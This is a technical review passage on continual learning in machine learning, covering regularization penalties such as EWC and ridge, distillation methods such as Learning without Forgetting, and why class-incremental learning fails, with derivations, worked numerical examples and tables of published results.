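*A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works out how far the improvement can go when tasks keep arriving. In the paper's setting, every task is a linear regression with the same true weights $w_*$, and each label is the weighted sum of an example's inputs plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The tasks differ in their inputs, so one may be informative about some weights and another about others. A single task may also have fewer examples than there are weights. A model's error is the expected squared distance between its weights and $w_*$. Because the tasks share $w_*$, the same error measure applies to every task, old and new.

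Their benchmark is a model that learns from the pooled data of all $T$ tasks. Its error is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{1}{M_{T,j}},$$

where $M_{T,j}$ is the total information that the $T$ tasks carry about direction $j$. Each task adds to this total its number of examples multiplied by a measure of how widely its inputs vary along that direction. (The formula assumes that the same $p$ directions work for every task.) A new task can only increase the denominators, so the error never rises.

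Zhao and colleagues then looked for the penalty that comes closest to this without access to the old data. The best strength for direction $j$ during task $t$ turned out to be

$$\lambda_{t,j} = \frac{1}{n_t}\left(M_{t-1,j} + \frac{\sigma^2}{e_j}\right),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of examples in task $t$, and $e_j$ is the squared error of the initial weights along that direction. In words, the penalty on a direction should be proportional to how much the earlier tasks revealed about it, relative to the size of the new dataset. The resulting error has the same form as the benchmark, with $\sigma^2/e_j$ added to each denominator. It is therefore slightly lower than the error from pooled data, because the penalty also operates during the first task and the pooled model has nothing equivalent.

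Suppose that in one direction the noise variance and the initial error are both 1, and each task contributes 9 units of information. The error is then 1/10 after the first task, 1/19 after the second and 1/28 after the third. Zhao and colleagues define forgetting as the average rise in error on old tasks since each was learned, and with their penalty it is zero or negative after every task. The order of the tasks also does not affect the final error.

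The exact formula requires $e_j$, which depends on the unknown $w_*$. The practical version drops that term and keeps only the sum of the old tasks' information. In linear regression, this sum is the Fisher information. When all tasks have the same number of examples, the method is online EWC without discounting of older tasks, except that it stores the whole matrix. In simulations with 20 tasks, 200 weights and 150 examples per task, the practical version's error kept falling and converged to that of the pooled model.

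Zhao and colleagues also tested a method with no penalty, which moves from the old weights to the nearest ones that fit the new data perfectly. Its error stayed nearly constant over the 20 tasks. When there are more weights than examples, a perfect fit also fits the noise, and they prove that this keeps the error above a minimum level regardless of what came before. Even if the old weights were exactly right, training on a new task would make them less accurate. Both methods received the same new data, so the penalized method's steady improvement depended on the penalty.

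### Why one strength for all weights can fail

Storing a full matrix is expensive, and the simplest alternative is a ridge penalty, which multiplies the squared distance from the old weights by a single number. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derived exactly what it does to an old task when two linear regressions share the same true weights. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the curvatures of the old and new losses along direction $i$, let $n$ be the number of examples in each task and let $\mu$ be the penalty strength. The expected change in the old task's error, on fresh labels for the same inputs, is

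$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - b_i - 2\mu)\,b_i}{(b_i+\mu)^2},$$

with the sum running over the directions about which the old data carried any information. A direction contributes an improvement whenever $a_i$ is less than $b_i + 2\mu$.

If the curvatures are equal and there is no penalty, the change on the earlier task is zero, as in the averages for the one-weight model with $d = 0$. In directions where the new data are more informative than the old, training improves the earlier task even without a penalty. Where they are less informative, training without a penalty harms the earlier task, but training with a strong enough penalty improves it. With an old curvature of 10 and a new curvature of 1, any $\mu$ above 4.5 is enough. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the weights stop moving and the change shrinks to zero.

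The improvement along a direction is greatest when the penalty matches the old curvature, $\mu = a_i$. The penalty then removes a fraction $b_i/(a_i+b_i)$ of the old error in that direction. A ridge penalty is limited because it uses one $\mu$ for all directions, so it can match only one value of $a_i$ at a time.

Zhao and colleagues show how bad the mismatch can be in an example with two weights. The first task's inputs vary widely along the first weight and hardly at all along the second, and the second task's inputs do the reverse. For suitable sample sizes and input variation, ridge's error can exceed that of their penalty by any factor, even with the best possible ridge strength.

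One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why. With 100 examples per task and a noise variance of 1, the first task has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.0001 along the second, while the second task has curvature 0.01 along both. After the first task, the average squared error is 0.01 for the first weight and 100 for the second. The second task's data alone would give an error of 1 for each weight. It would therefore be sensible to keep the old value of the first weight and replace that of the second. But because the second task's curvature is the same along both weights, a ridge penalty keeps the same fraction of each old value. The best fraction is half, which gives a total excess error of about 0.51 over the two tasks. Joint training, or a penalty with the full matrix, reduces this to 0.02. With more examples, the error from either of these methods shrinks towards zero, but the error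 with the ridge penalty never drops below 0.5.

Such cases are extreme by design, and a well-tuned ridge penalty often does much better. Li and colleagues simulated pairs of tasks with 200 weights and three degrees of similarity. When the tasks were very similar, both plain training and the ridge penalty reduced the error as fast as joint training, up to a constant factor. On a less similar pair, the ridge penalty still matched that rate but plain training was slower. Both were slower than joint training on the most dissimilar pair. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the ridge penalty's error declined over the 20 tasks when the inputs had the same distribution throughout, but stayed roughly flat when the distribution changed from task to task.

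### What the improvement depends on

All these guarantees assume that the tasks have the same true weights, and without this the improvement can disappear. Zhao and colleagues expect their results to hold, with some extra error, when tasks differ slightly, but warn that with large differences continual learning "might not work at all". *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) studies ridge penalties with noisy labels. It proves that if all tasks share the same true weights, and the trainer picks the best penalty strength for the number of tasks, the average error falls as that number grows. It also proves that if each task's true weights vary randomly around a common mean, the average error under any fixed strength eventually starts to rise with every further task.

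A trainer may be able to tell in advance whether a new task will improve performance on an old one. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) proposes two conditions for this, both of which the trainer can check on the weights before training begins. The new task's gradient should lie largely in the space spanned by the old task's inputs, and it should not conflict with the old task's gradient. In the one-weight example, the second condition depends on whether the new task pulls the weight up or down from 0.8. The stored training loss is flat there, so the trainer needs some record of the old task beyond the anchor and the curvature to tell which direction would improve it.

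Memory is a second limit, since a full matrix for 200 weights has 40,000 entries, more than the 30,000 input values in one of the simulated tasks. In linear regression, the matrix and the anchor together determine the old training loss up to a constant, so one could object that the method has not really given up the old data. Karpel and colleagues similarly remark that when some set of weights fits every task exactly, a full matrix may be too much memory to allow, because a learner with that much memory can avoid forgetting altogether. The objection is fair as a point about memory use, but the equivalence with joint training still shows that a preservation term can improve an old task, because the matrix enters training only through such a term.

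In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman measure memory by the number of vectors needed to define the penalty. They find that error falls to the level of joint training as this number grows. With too few vectors, failure can be unavoidable. If the old task's information is spread evenly over $k+1$ perpendicular directions, there are new tasks for which no penalty built from $k$ vectors keeps the error small, because every such penalty leaves at least one direction unprotected.

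Most practical methods, including EWC, store a separate penalty strength for each weight. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, compared this with using a single strength for all weights. For tasks that share the same true weights and have inputs that vary equally in all directions, they found that a single strength does as well only if every weight starts equally far from its true value. When only a few weights had to change, individually chosen strengths did far better, including in a test on MNIST digits. But the formula they used to choose those strengths requires the true weights, which a real learner does not have.

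### Regression and classification

The equivalence with joint training also requires the old loss to be quadratic, which is exactly true for linear regression but not for classification. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* that this difference matters even for linear models. In regression, if some set of weights fits all tasks exactly, a penalty weighted by the full Fisher matrix prevents forgetting completely. The result extends to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training. In classification, the same kind of penalty can fail even when some set of weights classifies every example correctly.

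Evron and colleagues' counterexample has two weights and an old task of two examples with perpendicular inputs. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class, so that the model is right when its score is above zero. Evron and colleagues study the limit of a very weak penalty, where training in effect makes the smallest change to the weights that brings every score in the current task to at least 1. Starting from zero, the weights go to (1, 1). The two old examples are then equally important, so the full Fisher matrix gives both weights equal importance and the penalty is an ordinary ridge penalty.

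Now suppose that the new task has a single positive example with input (0.5, −1). With weights (1, 1), its score is −0.5. The smallest change in the weights that raises this score to 1 gives (1.6, −0.2), but the second old example then scores −0.2, so the model gets it wrong. The weights (4, 1) would have given all three examples a score of at least 1. Reaching them requires a large increase in the first weight, which would not have harmed the old task, since a higher score for a positive example is still correct. But the penalty grows just as fast when a weight rises as when it falls. That symmetry suits regression, where a prediction that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low.

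The move to (1.6, −0.2) still brought the weights closer to the set of weights that solve all tasks, reducing the distance from 3 to about 2.7. Evron and colleagues show that learning a task with a weak ridge penalty never increases this distance. If the tasks keep returning, the weights eventually reach that set, but this means training on the old data again. Without returning tasks, some task sequences leave the weights far from any joint solution, however many tasks arrive.

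Deep classifiers are even farther from the quadratic case, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move farther. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, which made the weights move more between tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks, average forgetting under EWC was 39 points at the lowest learning rate and between 58 and 65 points at the four higher ones. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because the network had learned each task better at the higher rates, and part of the extra forgetting came from having more accuracy to lose. Adding the losses back to the final accuracy gives roughly 52% just after learning at the lowest rate, against 70% to 79% at the others.

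Existing continual learning methods also rarely improve on old tasks, according to *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025). In that paper's tests, a projection method produced no such improvement on tasks where a model built from reusable parts did improve. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that weight penalties often do worse than replay, and that even the two together have not matched training on all the data. The regression results show that a weight penalty can raise an old score, but they give much less reason to expect a rise from a diagonal penalty on a deep classifier, where the tasks may need different weights and the stored importances describe the old loss only close to the anchor.

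## Distillation: copying the old model's answers, errors included

Distillation compares outputs instead of weights, so the weights can move any distance from their old values as long as the answers stay the same. The penalty is smallest when the new model repeats the old model's answers exactly, including the wrong ones.

### Learning without Forgetting, step by step

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, developed LwF for image classifiers whose tasks share most of their layers but have separate output layers. Suppose that a network can sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, and must now learn to identify species of birds. The ImageNet photographs are no longer available. LwF then takes three steps:

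1. Run each bird photograph through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the 1,000 old categories.
2. Add an output layer for the bird species, with random weights, and train that layer alone until it stops improving.
3. Train the whole network on the bird photographs with two losses. One compares the species predictions with the true labels. The other compares the network's current probabilities for the old categories with the recorded ones.

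If $p_i$ is the recorded probability of old category $i$ and $q_i$ the current one, the total loss is

$$L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o\sum_i p'_i \log q'_i, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

and $q'_i$ comes from $q_i$ in the same way. The number $T$ is the temperature, which Li and Hoiem set to 2. This means taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The small ones, which show what other categories the old network finds similar, therefore count for more. In practice the choice mattered little, since other ways of comparing the two sets of probabilities worked almost as well.

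Li and Hoiem also tried a ridge penalty, but LwF did better. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs, which a penalty on individual weights does not measure.

### The push back towards an old mistake

The gradient shows what the distillation term does to a student that has improved. Let $z_i$ be the student's raw score for category $i$, so that $q_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. At a temperature of 1, the term is

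$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i z_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

because the $p_i$ add up to 1. Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is simply

$$q_i - p_i,$$

the student's probability minus the teacher's. (At other temperatures it is $(q'_i - p'_i)/T$, which is also zero when the two models agree.) The true label does not appear anywhere in it.

Suppose the old model misclassified a picture, giving the right category a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. Training on the new task then changes the shared layers in a way that happens to help, and the student now gives the right category 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4.

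| | Right category | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gradient from distillation | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gradient from the true label | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so distillation lowers the score of the right category and raises the score of the wrong one. Training on the true label would do the opposite. The distillation penalty also grows as the student improves. It is 0.61 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, 0.79 at the student's current probabilities, and 1.64 if the student gives the right category a probability of 0.9.

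If the loss also included the true label at equal weight, the two gradients would cancel at a probability of 0.65, and the student would keep its correct answer. But LwF has labels only for the new task, so whether the student stays at 0.6 depends on the new task's loss. If that loss happens to push the right category's score up with a strength of 0.3, it balances the distillation term and the improvement survives. Like a weight penalty, distillation resists an improvement on the old task but doesn't rule it out.

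### Old answers to new questions

Distillation can also fail when the old model answers the old task perfectly, because LwF compares the old and new models only on the new task's inputs. In the two-weight model, after training on A, the output on B's input is 1, but the right answer is 3. If the distillation and task B losses are squared errors of equal strength, training on B ends at the weights (2, 1), where the output on B's input is 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The model then outputs 3 on A instead of 2, just as it did with EWC's diagonal penalty. If the distillation term used A's input instead, where the old model correctly outputs 2, training would reach (3, −1), which solves both tasks.

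Li and Hoiem warned that new images may be a poor sample of the old task, and their results show how much this can matter. They started with networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs of scenes, and then trained them on one new task. The table gives accuracy on the old task after this training for four of their seven pairs of old and new tasks.

| Old task → new task | Unchanged network | No defence | LwF | Joint training |
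|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → everyday objects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet → birds | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Places365 → birds | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet → handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

The everyday objects were very similar to ImageNet's, and LwF lost less than a point. It lost more than seven points with handwritten digits. Joint training lost almost nothing with the digits, so one network could do both tasks, but the digit images were poorly suited to preserving performance on ImageNet, as Li and Hoiem had expected. With Places365 and birds, joint training lost 1.5 points, so part of LwF's 3.8-point loss probably came from a conflict between the tasks.

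In all seven pairs, LwF retained more of the earlier performance than training with no protection against forgetting, but it never surpassed the unchanged network. Joint training, which used the old images and their true labels, did not surpass it either. A network already trained on a million photographs has little to gain from a few thousand more, so these results are weak evidence about whether distillation prevents improvement where improvement is possible.

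*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) concludes that LwF helps when the old and new tasks look alike. Li and Hoiem suggest keeping some unlabelled images to represent the old tasks. That would be enough in the two-weight model, because the old model's answer on A's input is correct.

### When each student becomes the next teacher

Each time Li and Hoiem added a task, they recorded new target answers for the earlier tasks from the current network. Any damage from learning the second task therefore became part of the targets used when training on the third.

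The gradient shows how this builds up. Suppose the original network gives the right category a probability of 0.9 on an old picture, and each new task pushes that category's score down with a strength of 0.1. Training stops where the distillation term balances the push, which is at a probability 0.1 below the teacher's. If each student becomes the next teacher, the probability falls by 0.1 with each task and reaches 0.5 after four. If the original network remains the teacher, the probability stays at 0.8 however many tasks follow.

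Real tasks do not all change the model in the same direction, but several groups have described this kind of decline. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) calls the damaged network an "ill" model and notes that its deviations accumulate once it becomes the teacher. *Teacher Agent* (2023) finds the same problem in video recognition and replaces the old network with a generator of more reliable targets. *Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) lets the teacher adapt to the new data, which helped most consistently over long sequences of equally sized tasks.

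An older teacher can avoid the accumulation, and it could even restore part of a lost score, just as a weight penalty can when its anchor predates the loss. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a language model that learned eight tasks in sequence with some replay, saving a copy of its trainable weights after each task. When the teacher was the copy saved just after the replayed task, final accuracy averaged 0.458, against 0.439 with the latest copy. This difference is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between runs. In a sequence of three tasks, the latest copy did about as well as the one saved just after the replayed task, or slightly better. This fits the idea that a recent teacher is more complete but drifts further as tasks accumulate.

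In a separate test with 15 tasks, Meng and colleagues tried to avoid the teacher's bad answers by copying it only where it was right, but this made the results much worse.

| Distillation in the 15-task test | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.584 |
| Teacher chosen by similarity to the current inputs | 0.724 |
| Random earlier teacher for each batch | 0.715 |
| Best earlier teacher for each batch | 0.715 |
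| Only the teacher's correct answers | 0.602 |

A random teacher did about as well as the best one, so the gain over no distillation is very unlikely to have come from what a particular teacher had learned. Meng and colleagues conclude that the teacher works as an anchor that keeps the model from drifting, and that its specific knowledge adds little. An earlier teacher is probably wrong on many of a new task's examples. If so, the filter removed much of the anchoring effect along with the errors. Copying errors therefore seems to help distillation retain old skills, even though it hinders improving them. The result may not carry over to other settings, because all the teachers were small modifications of one frozen model and so shared most of their behaviour.

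### Students that outperform their teachers

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that students often outperform their teachers, even when both have exactly the same design, so distillation must do more than copy. They trained a network on labelled images, then trained a second network from new random weights to match the first one's outputs on the same images. The table shows test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of network.

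| Test error (%) | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million weights | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 |

Every student beat its teacher, and training without the labels improved the students further. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, five of eight students improved and three did slightly worse.

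The gains are compatible with a gradient that is zero when the student matches the teacher on the training images, because the two can still differ on test images. The students also got the labels indirectly, since the teacher outputs they copied already contained the right answers. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally classified all the CIFAR training images correctly, so a case like the 0.3 and 0.7 above would almost never have occurred.

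Their experiments with language models support this explanation. The teacher models were far from fitting their training text perfectly, and the students improved only when the loss also included the true next words. With this combined loss, the larger model's test perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word) fell from 71.87 to 68.56.

It is less clear what the teacher adds to the labels. One possibility is that its probabilities for the wrong categories carry useful information, such as how much a particular cat resembles a dog. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled those probabilities among the wrong categories, all four CIFAR-100 students still beat their teachers, but by less, so similarity between categories explains only part of the gain. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) attributes the improvement over repeated rounds to the teachers'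 predictions becoming less certain and varying more between examples. Its argument assumes that the true class usually has a much higher probability than the others. Lowering the teacher's confidence can help a student generalize when the teacher is right, but it doesn't correct the teacher's errors.

Even with the original data, repeated distillation may not be the best use of computing time. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging the predictions of a first network and two successive students did worse than averaging those of networks trained independently from scratch.

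Continual learning lacks most of the conditions that helped born-again students outperform their teachers. In LwF, the student learns from the old model's outputs on images that model never trained on, with no labels to show whether those outputs are right. The student also starts with the teacher's weights instead of random ones. Storing the old images and labels would remove the first difference, but it would make the method a form of replay.

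### A second teacher for the new task

A fixed teacher can also hold back new learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that training with the frozen starting model as teacher was stable but gave consistently worse results, because the teacher did not reflect what the student had since learned. Using the student as its own teacher made training unstable. A running average of the student's recent weights worked best as the teacher.

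Other methods add a teacher that has already learned the new task. In *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025), one network learns the new task without regard for the old ones, then teaches a second network that must handle both old and new tasks. Flashback Learning, from *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea within a single network. It trains the old model briefly on the new task and saves the result. It then resets the network to the old model and trains again, with one distillation term towards the old model and another towards the saved one.

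Mahmoodi and colleagues prove that the two terms together act like a single teacher whose outputs are a weighted average of the two teachers' outputs. Suppose the second teacher in the earlier case gives the right category 0.8. With equal weights, the combined target is 0.55, and the push on the student at 0.6 falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But the second teacher learned from the new task's data, so it can correct the old model's mistake only if learning the new task happened to help with the old one. It adds no further information about the old task.

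Mahmoodi and colleagues added Flashback Learning to a version of LwF and measured average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Final average accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, LwF | 43.14 | 16.22 | 24.18 |
| Class-incremental, with Flashback | 45.88 | 21.13 | 25.58 |
| Task-incremental, LwF | 93.28 | 61.40 | 65.45 |
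| Task-incremental, with Flashback | 96.79 | 64.59 | 67.21 |

Training with Flashback took the same total number of passes through the data as training without it, but the method needs about twice the memory for what it stores. The largest gain, 4.91 points over plain LwF on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, is the least certain because the LwF figure comes from earlier papers. When Mahmoodi and colleagues reran another method on the same benchmark, it scored about 1.5 points below its published result.

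The second teacher's influence must be small. Adding Flashback to iCaRL, a method that combines distillation and replay, raised accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 70.21% to 73.52% when the new term had a weight of 0.001, but lowered it to 69.19% when the weight was 1.

Backward transfer improved for four of the five methods that Mahmoodi and colleagues tested, but a less negative score may mean only that accuracy on old tasks fell by less. For LwF on Split CIFAR-100, their ratio of average forgetting to accuracy on the newest classes fell only from 64% to 61%, so the network still lost much of what it had learned about the earlier classes.

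## Telling old classes from new ones without the old data

In Mahmoodi and colleagues' tests, LwF was far less accurate when the tester did not specify the task. A network can still distinguish the old classes from one another but misclassify most of their images as newer classes. Forgetting explains part of this, but another cause is that training never compares the old images with the new classes. That would remain a problem even if a penalty protected the old weights perfectly.

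### The comparison that training never makes

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, set out the argument for a network whose earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x)$. The output layer holds one weight vector $A_i$ for each class, and the class's score is the product $\langle\phi(x), A_i\rangle$. The network answers with the class that scores highest. The argument has four steps:

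1. Training on the first task makes each image score higher on its own class than on the other classes of that task.
2. Suppose that a regularization method preserves all of this perfectly.
3. The second task adds a vector for each new class. To classify an old image of class $i$ correctly, the network now also needs $\langle\phi(x), A_i\rangle > \langle\phi(x), A_j\rangle$ for every new class $j$.
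4. During the first task the vectors $A_j$ did not exist, and during the second the old images are gone. So training can never measure the right-hand side, and has no means of correcting the inequality where it is false.

Their numerical example has two tasks with two points each, and uses the points themselves as features. The first task has the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and training finds the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second has the points (0, −2) and (−3, −2), and training finds the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which leaves the first task's vectors unchanged. The table gives every point's score for every class.

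| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), from class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1), from class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2), from class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2), from class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Within each task, every point scores higher on its own class than on the other one. But the first point scores 1 on its own class and 4 on class 3, so the network now assigns it to class 3. Lesort and colleagues discuss only this error, although the other three points are also misclassified once all four classes compete. The errors on the last two points arise because the new vectors were trained only against each other. Training with a shared output layer would correct them by comparing the new points with the old classes as well, but it could not do the same for the first two points without the old data.

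The vectors (0, −1) and (−1, −0.5) for the new classes would classify all four points correctly without any change to the old vectors. Training moves the new vectors, so it could make the inequality true by accident. Lesort and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if the inequality is false when the second task starts, the learning algorithm cannot change it. The proof shows that a regularization method cannot guarantee the right result, because it cannot measure whether the inequality holds without the old data.

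The same gap affects the features the network learns. Suppose the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both, so a network could get every answer right without learning any feature that separates a cat from a dog. Preserving what it learned in the first task would not supply that feature. The problem is worse if a task contains only one class, because the network has nothing to distinguish and so learns nothing worth protecting. *Continual Learning* (2020), Lesort's doctoral thesis, adds that the proof applies to any pair of classes that never share a task, even if other classes reappear in later tasks.

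Creating all the output vectors at the start made little difference to EWC in a 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, who did so because the Bayesian reading of EWC requires it. EWC scored 20.64% on class-incremental Split MNIST, against 19.89% for a network with no defence. This design is a possible objection to the fourth step, because training on the first task would then teach the network to give the unused classes low scores on the old images, and the penalty would have something to preserve.

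### Accuracy with and without the task's name

If the missing comparison is the problem, regularization should work when the tester names the task and fail when the tester does not. Lesort and colleagues tested this by training a network on three ten-class datasets in sequence: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. In one version, the network had a separate output layer for each dataset, and the tester said which to use. In the other, a single output layer covered all 30 classes.

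EWC and two related methods did much better than plain training with separate layers, but almost no better with the shared layer. The exception there was a variant of EWC that keeps some of the interactions between weights, and its small advantage was unstable. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both versions. Lesort and colleagues had tuned the penalty strengths on the version with separate layers, which might have put the methods at a disadvantage with the shared layer. But *Continual Learning* chose the best of eight strengths for each model in the earlier run and got the same result, with the first dataset forgotten almost at once.

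van de Ven and Tolias give figures for all three test conditions on Split MNIST.

| Average accuracy (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| SI | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| LwF | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |

When the tester told the model which pair of digits to choose between, every method scored within about a percentage point of training on all the data. In the class-incremental test, the two weight penalties gave no benefit. Weak penalties are an unlikely explanation, since van de Ven and Tolias searched a wide range of strengths and settled on values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones.

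EWC's 63.95% in the domain-incremental column has a different cause. Every task in that test shares the same two answers, so keeping the network's answers on the old images would have been enough, unlike in the class-incremental test. The score means that EWC failed to keep them.

The two causes can be separated on the shuffled digits, where each task scrambles the pixels differently. EWC scored 94.31% when the network only had to name the digit, because all ten digits appear in every task. It scored 25.04% when the network also had to name the shuffle, which requires telling apart classes from different tasks. In the task-incremental test on these images, LwF scored 69.84%, below the 81.79% reached with no defence against forgetting, presumably because one task's scrambled images are no use for preserving answers about another's.

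Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental prediction into finding the right task and finding the right class within it. They prove that doing well at both is necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. On Split MNIST, EWC's accuracy is about 99% when it is given the task and about 20% when it isn't. If it chooses classes within a task equally well in both tests, it finds the right task about one time in five, which is no better than always choosing the latest of the five tasks.

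The difference between weight penalties and distillation is clearer on harder images. Van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. In all their networks, the first layers had already been trained on a similar dataset and stayed fixed.

| Average accuracy (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
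| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay of generated images | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

EWC again fails in the class-incremental test. LwF reaches about half the accuracy of joint training. It far outperforms replay of generated images, probably because those images were poor. EWC's success in the task-incremental test is less impressive given that ten separate smaller networks, which cannot forget, averaged 76.83%.

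### How new images push down the old classes

According to *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026), training on the new task not only leaves out the old classes but also directly suppresses them, and no weight penalty can prevent that suppression.

Their starting point is the gradient of the ordinary classification loss. Let $z_c$ be the score of class $c$, $p_c$ the probability that the network gives it, and $y$ the correct class of a new image. The gradient is then

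$$\sum_{c\ \text{new}} (p_c - \mathbf{1}_{c=y})\,\nabla z_c \;+\; \sum_{c\ \text{old}} p_c\,\nabla z_c,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{c=y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The first sum teaches the new task. The second, which de Haan and colleagues call the interference term, lowers the score of every old class in proportion to its current probability. If old and new images share features, as most photographs do, the old classes' scores fall on old images too.

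The interference differs from image to image. For example, if a network has learned cats and dogs and is now learning cars and lorries, the interference can differ between two pictures of cars.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| First picture, gradient on the score | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Second picture, probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
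| Second picture, gradient on the score | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The first picture pushes the cat score down five times as hard as the second does. A weight penalty depends only on the weights, so at any moment its gradient is the same for every picture and cannot exactly cancel both pushes. This proof holds for any penalty of this kind, however accurately it describes the old loss.

The proof is correct, but it explains less than de Haan and colleagues want it to. For example, the cat output has a bias, a weight that is simply added to the cat score. Training on the two pictures pushes this bias down by 0.5 and 0.1. A penalty that pushed it up by 0.3 each time would match neither push, but would cancel their total exactly. De Haan and colleagues grant that a penalty can balance the average interference, but they argue that the variation around the average keeps suppressing the old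 classes.

Joint training is a problem for this argument. The loss on the old images, with all the classes competing, is a function of the weights alone, so it counts as a weight penalty under the terms of the proof. Like any such penalty, it cannot cancel the interference for each individual picture. Yet adding it to the new loss gives joint training, which scored 98.2% in de Haan and colleagues' own class-incremental test on Split MNIST. The interference term is also reasonable in itself, since a picture of a car *should* get a low cat score. Sequential training lacks the opposite push from pictures of cats, and EWC's quadratic penalty is evidently a poor substitute for it.

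Their experiment with a better stand-in is more informative. They trained a small network on two pairs of digits and compared the usual diagonal Fisher with the full matrix, which is feasible to compute for a network that small. Every method started from the same weights and reached 90% accuracy on the second pair after the same number of steps. With either version of the penalty, the loss over all four digits fell at first, levelled off and then rose as training continued. So even the full Fisher matrix was not enough, but it was computed at the old weights and becomes less accurate as the weights move.

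Other evidence suggests that the quality of the importance estimate does matter. EWC-DR, which changes only how EWC estimates importance, finished at nearly 59% accuracy on ImageNet-Subset, far above EWC. A network that recognized only the first half of the classes would have scored at most 50%, so this one must have told at least some later classes from earlier ones, using only a weight penalty to prevent forgetting.

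The proof also doesn't cover distillation, because distillation's gradient depends on the image. When a picture of a car pushes the cat score below the old model's value for that picture, distillation pushes it back up. This may be why LwF did so much better than EWC on CIFAR-100. The remedy is crude, though. In the version that van de Ven and Tolias tested, the old model's targets gave the new classes zero probability, so the two parts of the loss conflicted on every new image.

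### Better accuracy from the same stored information

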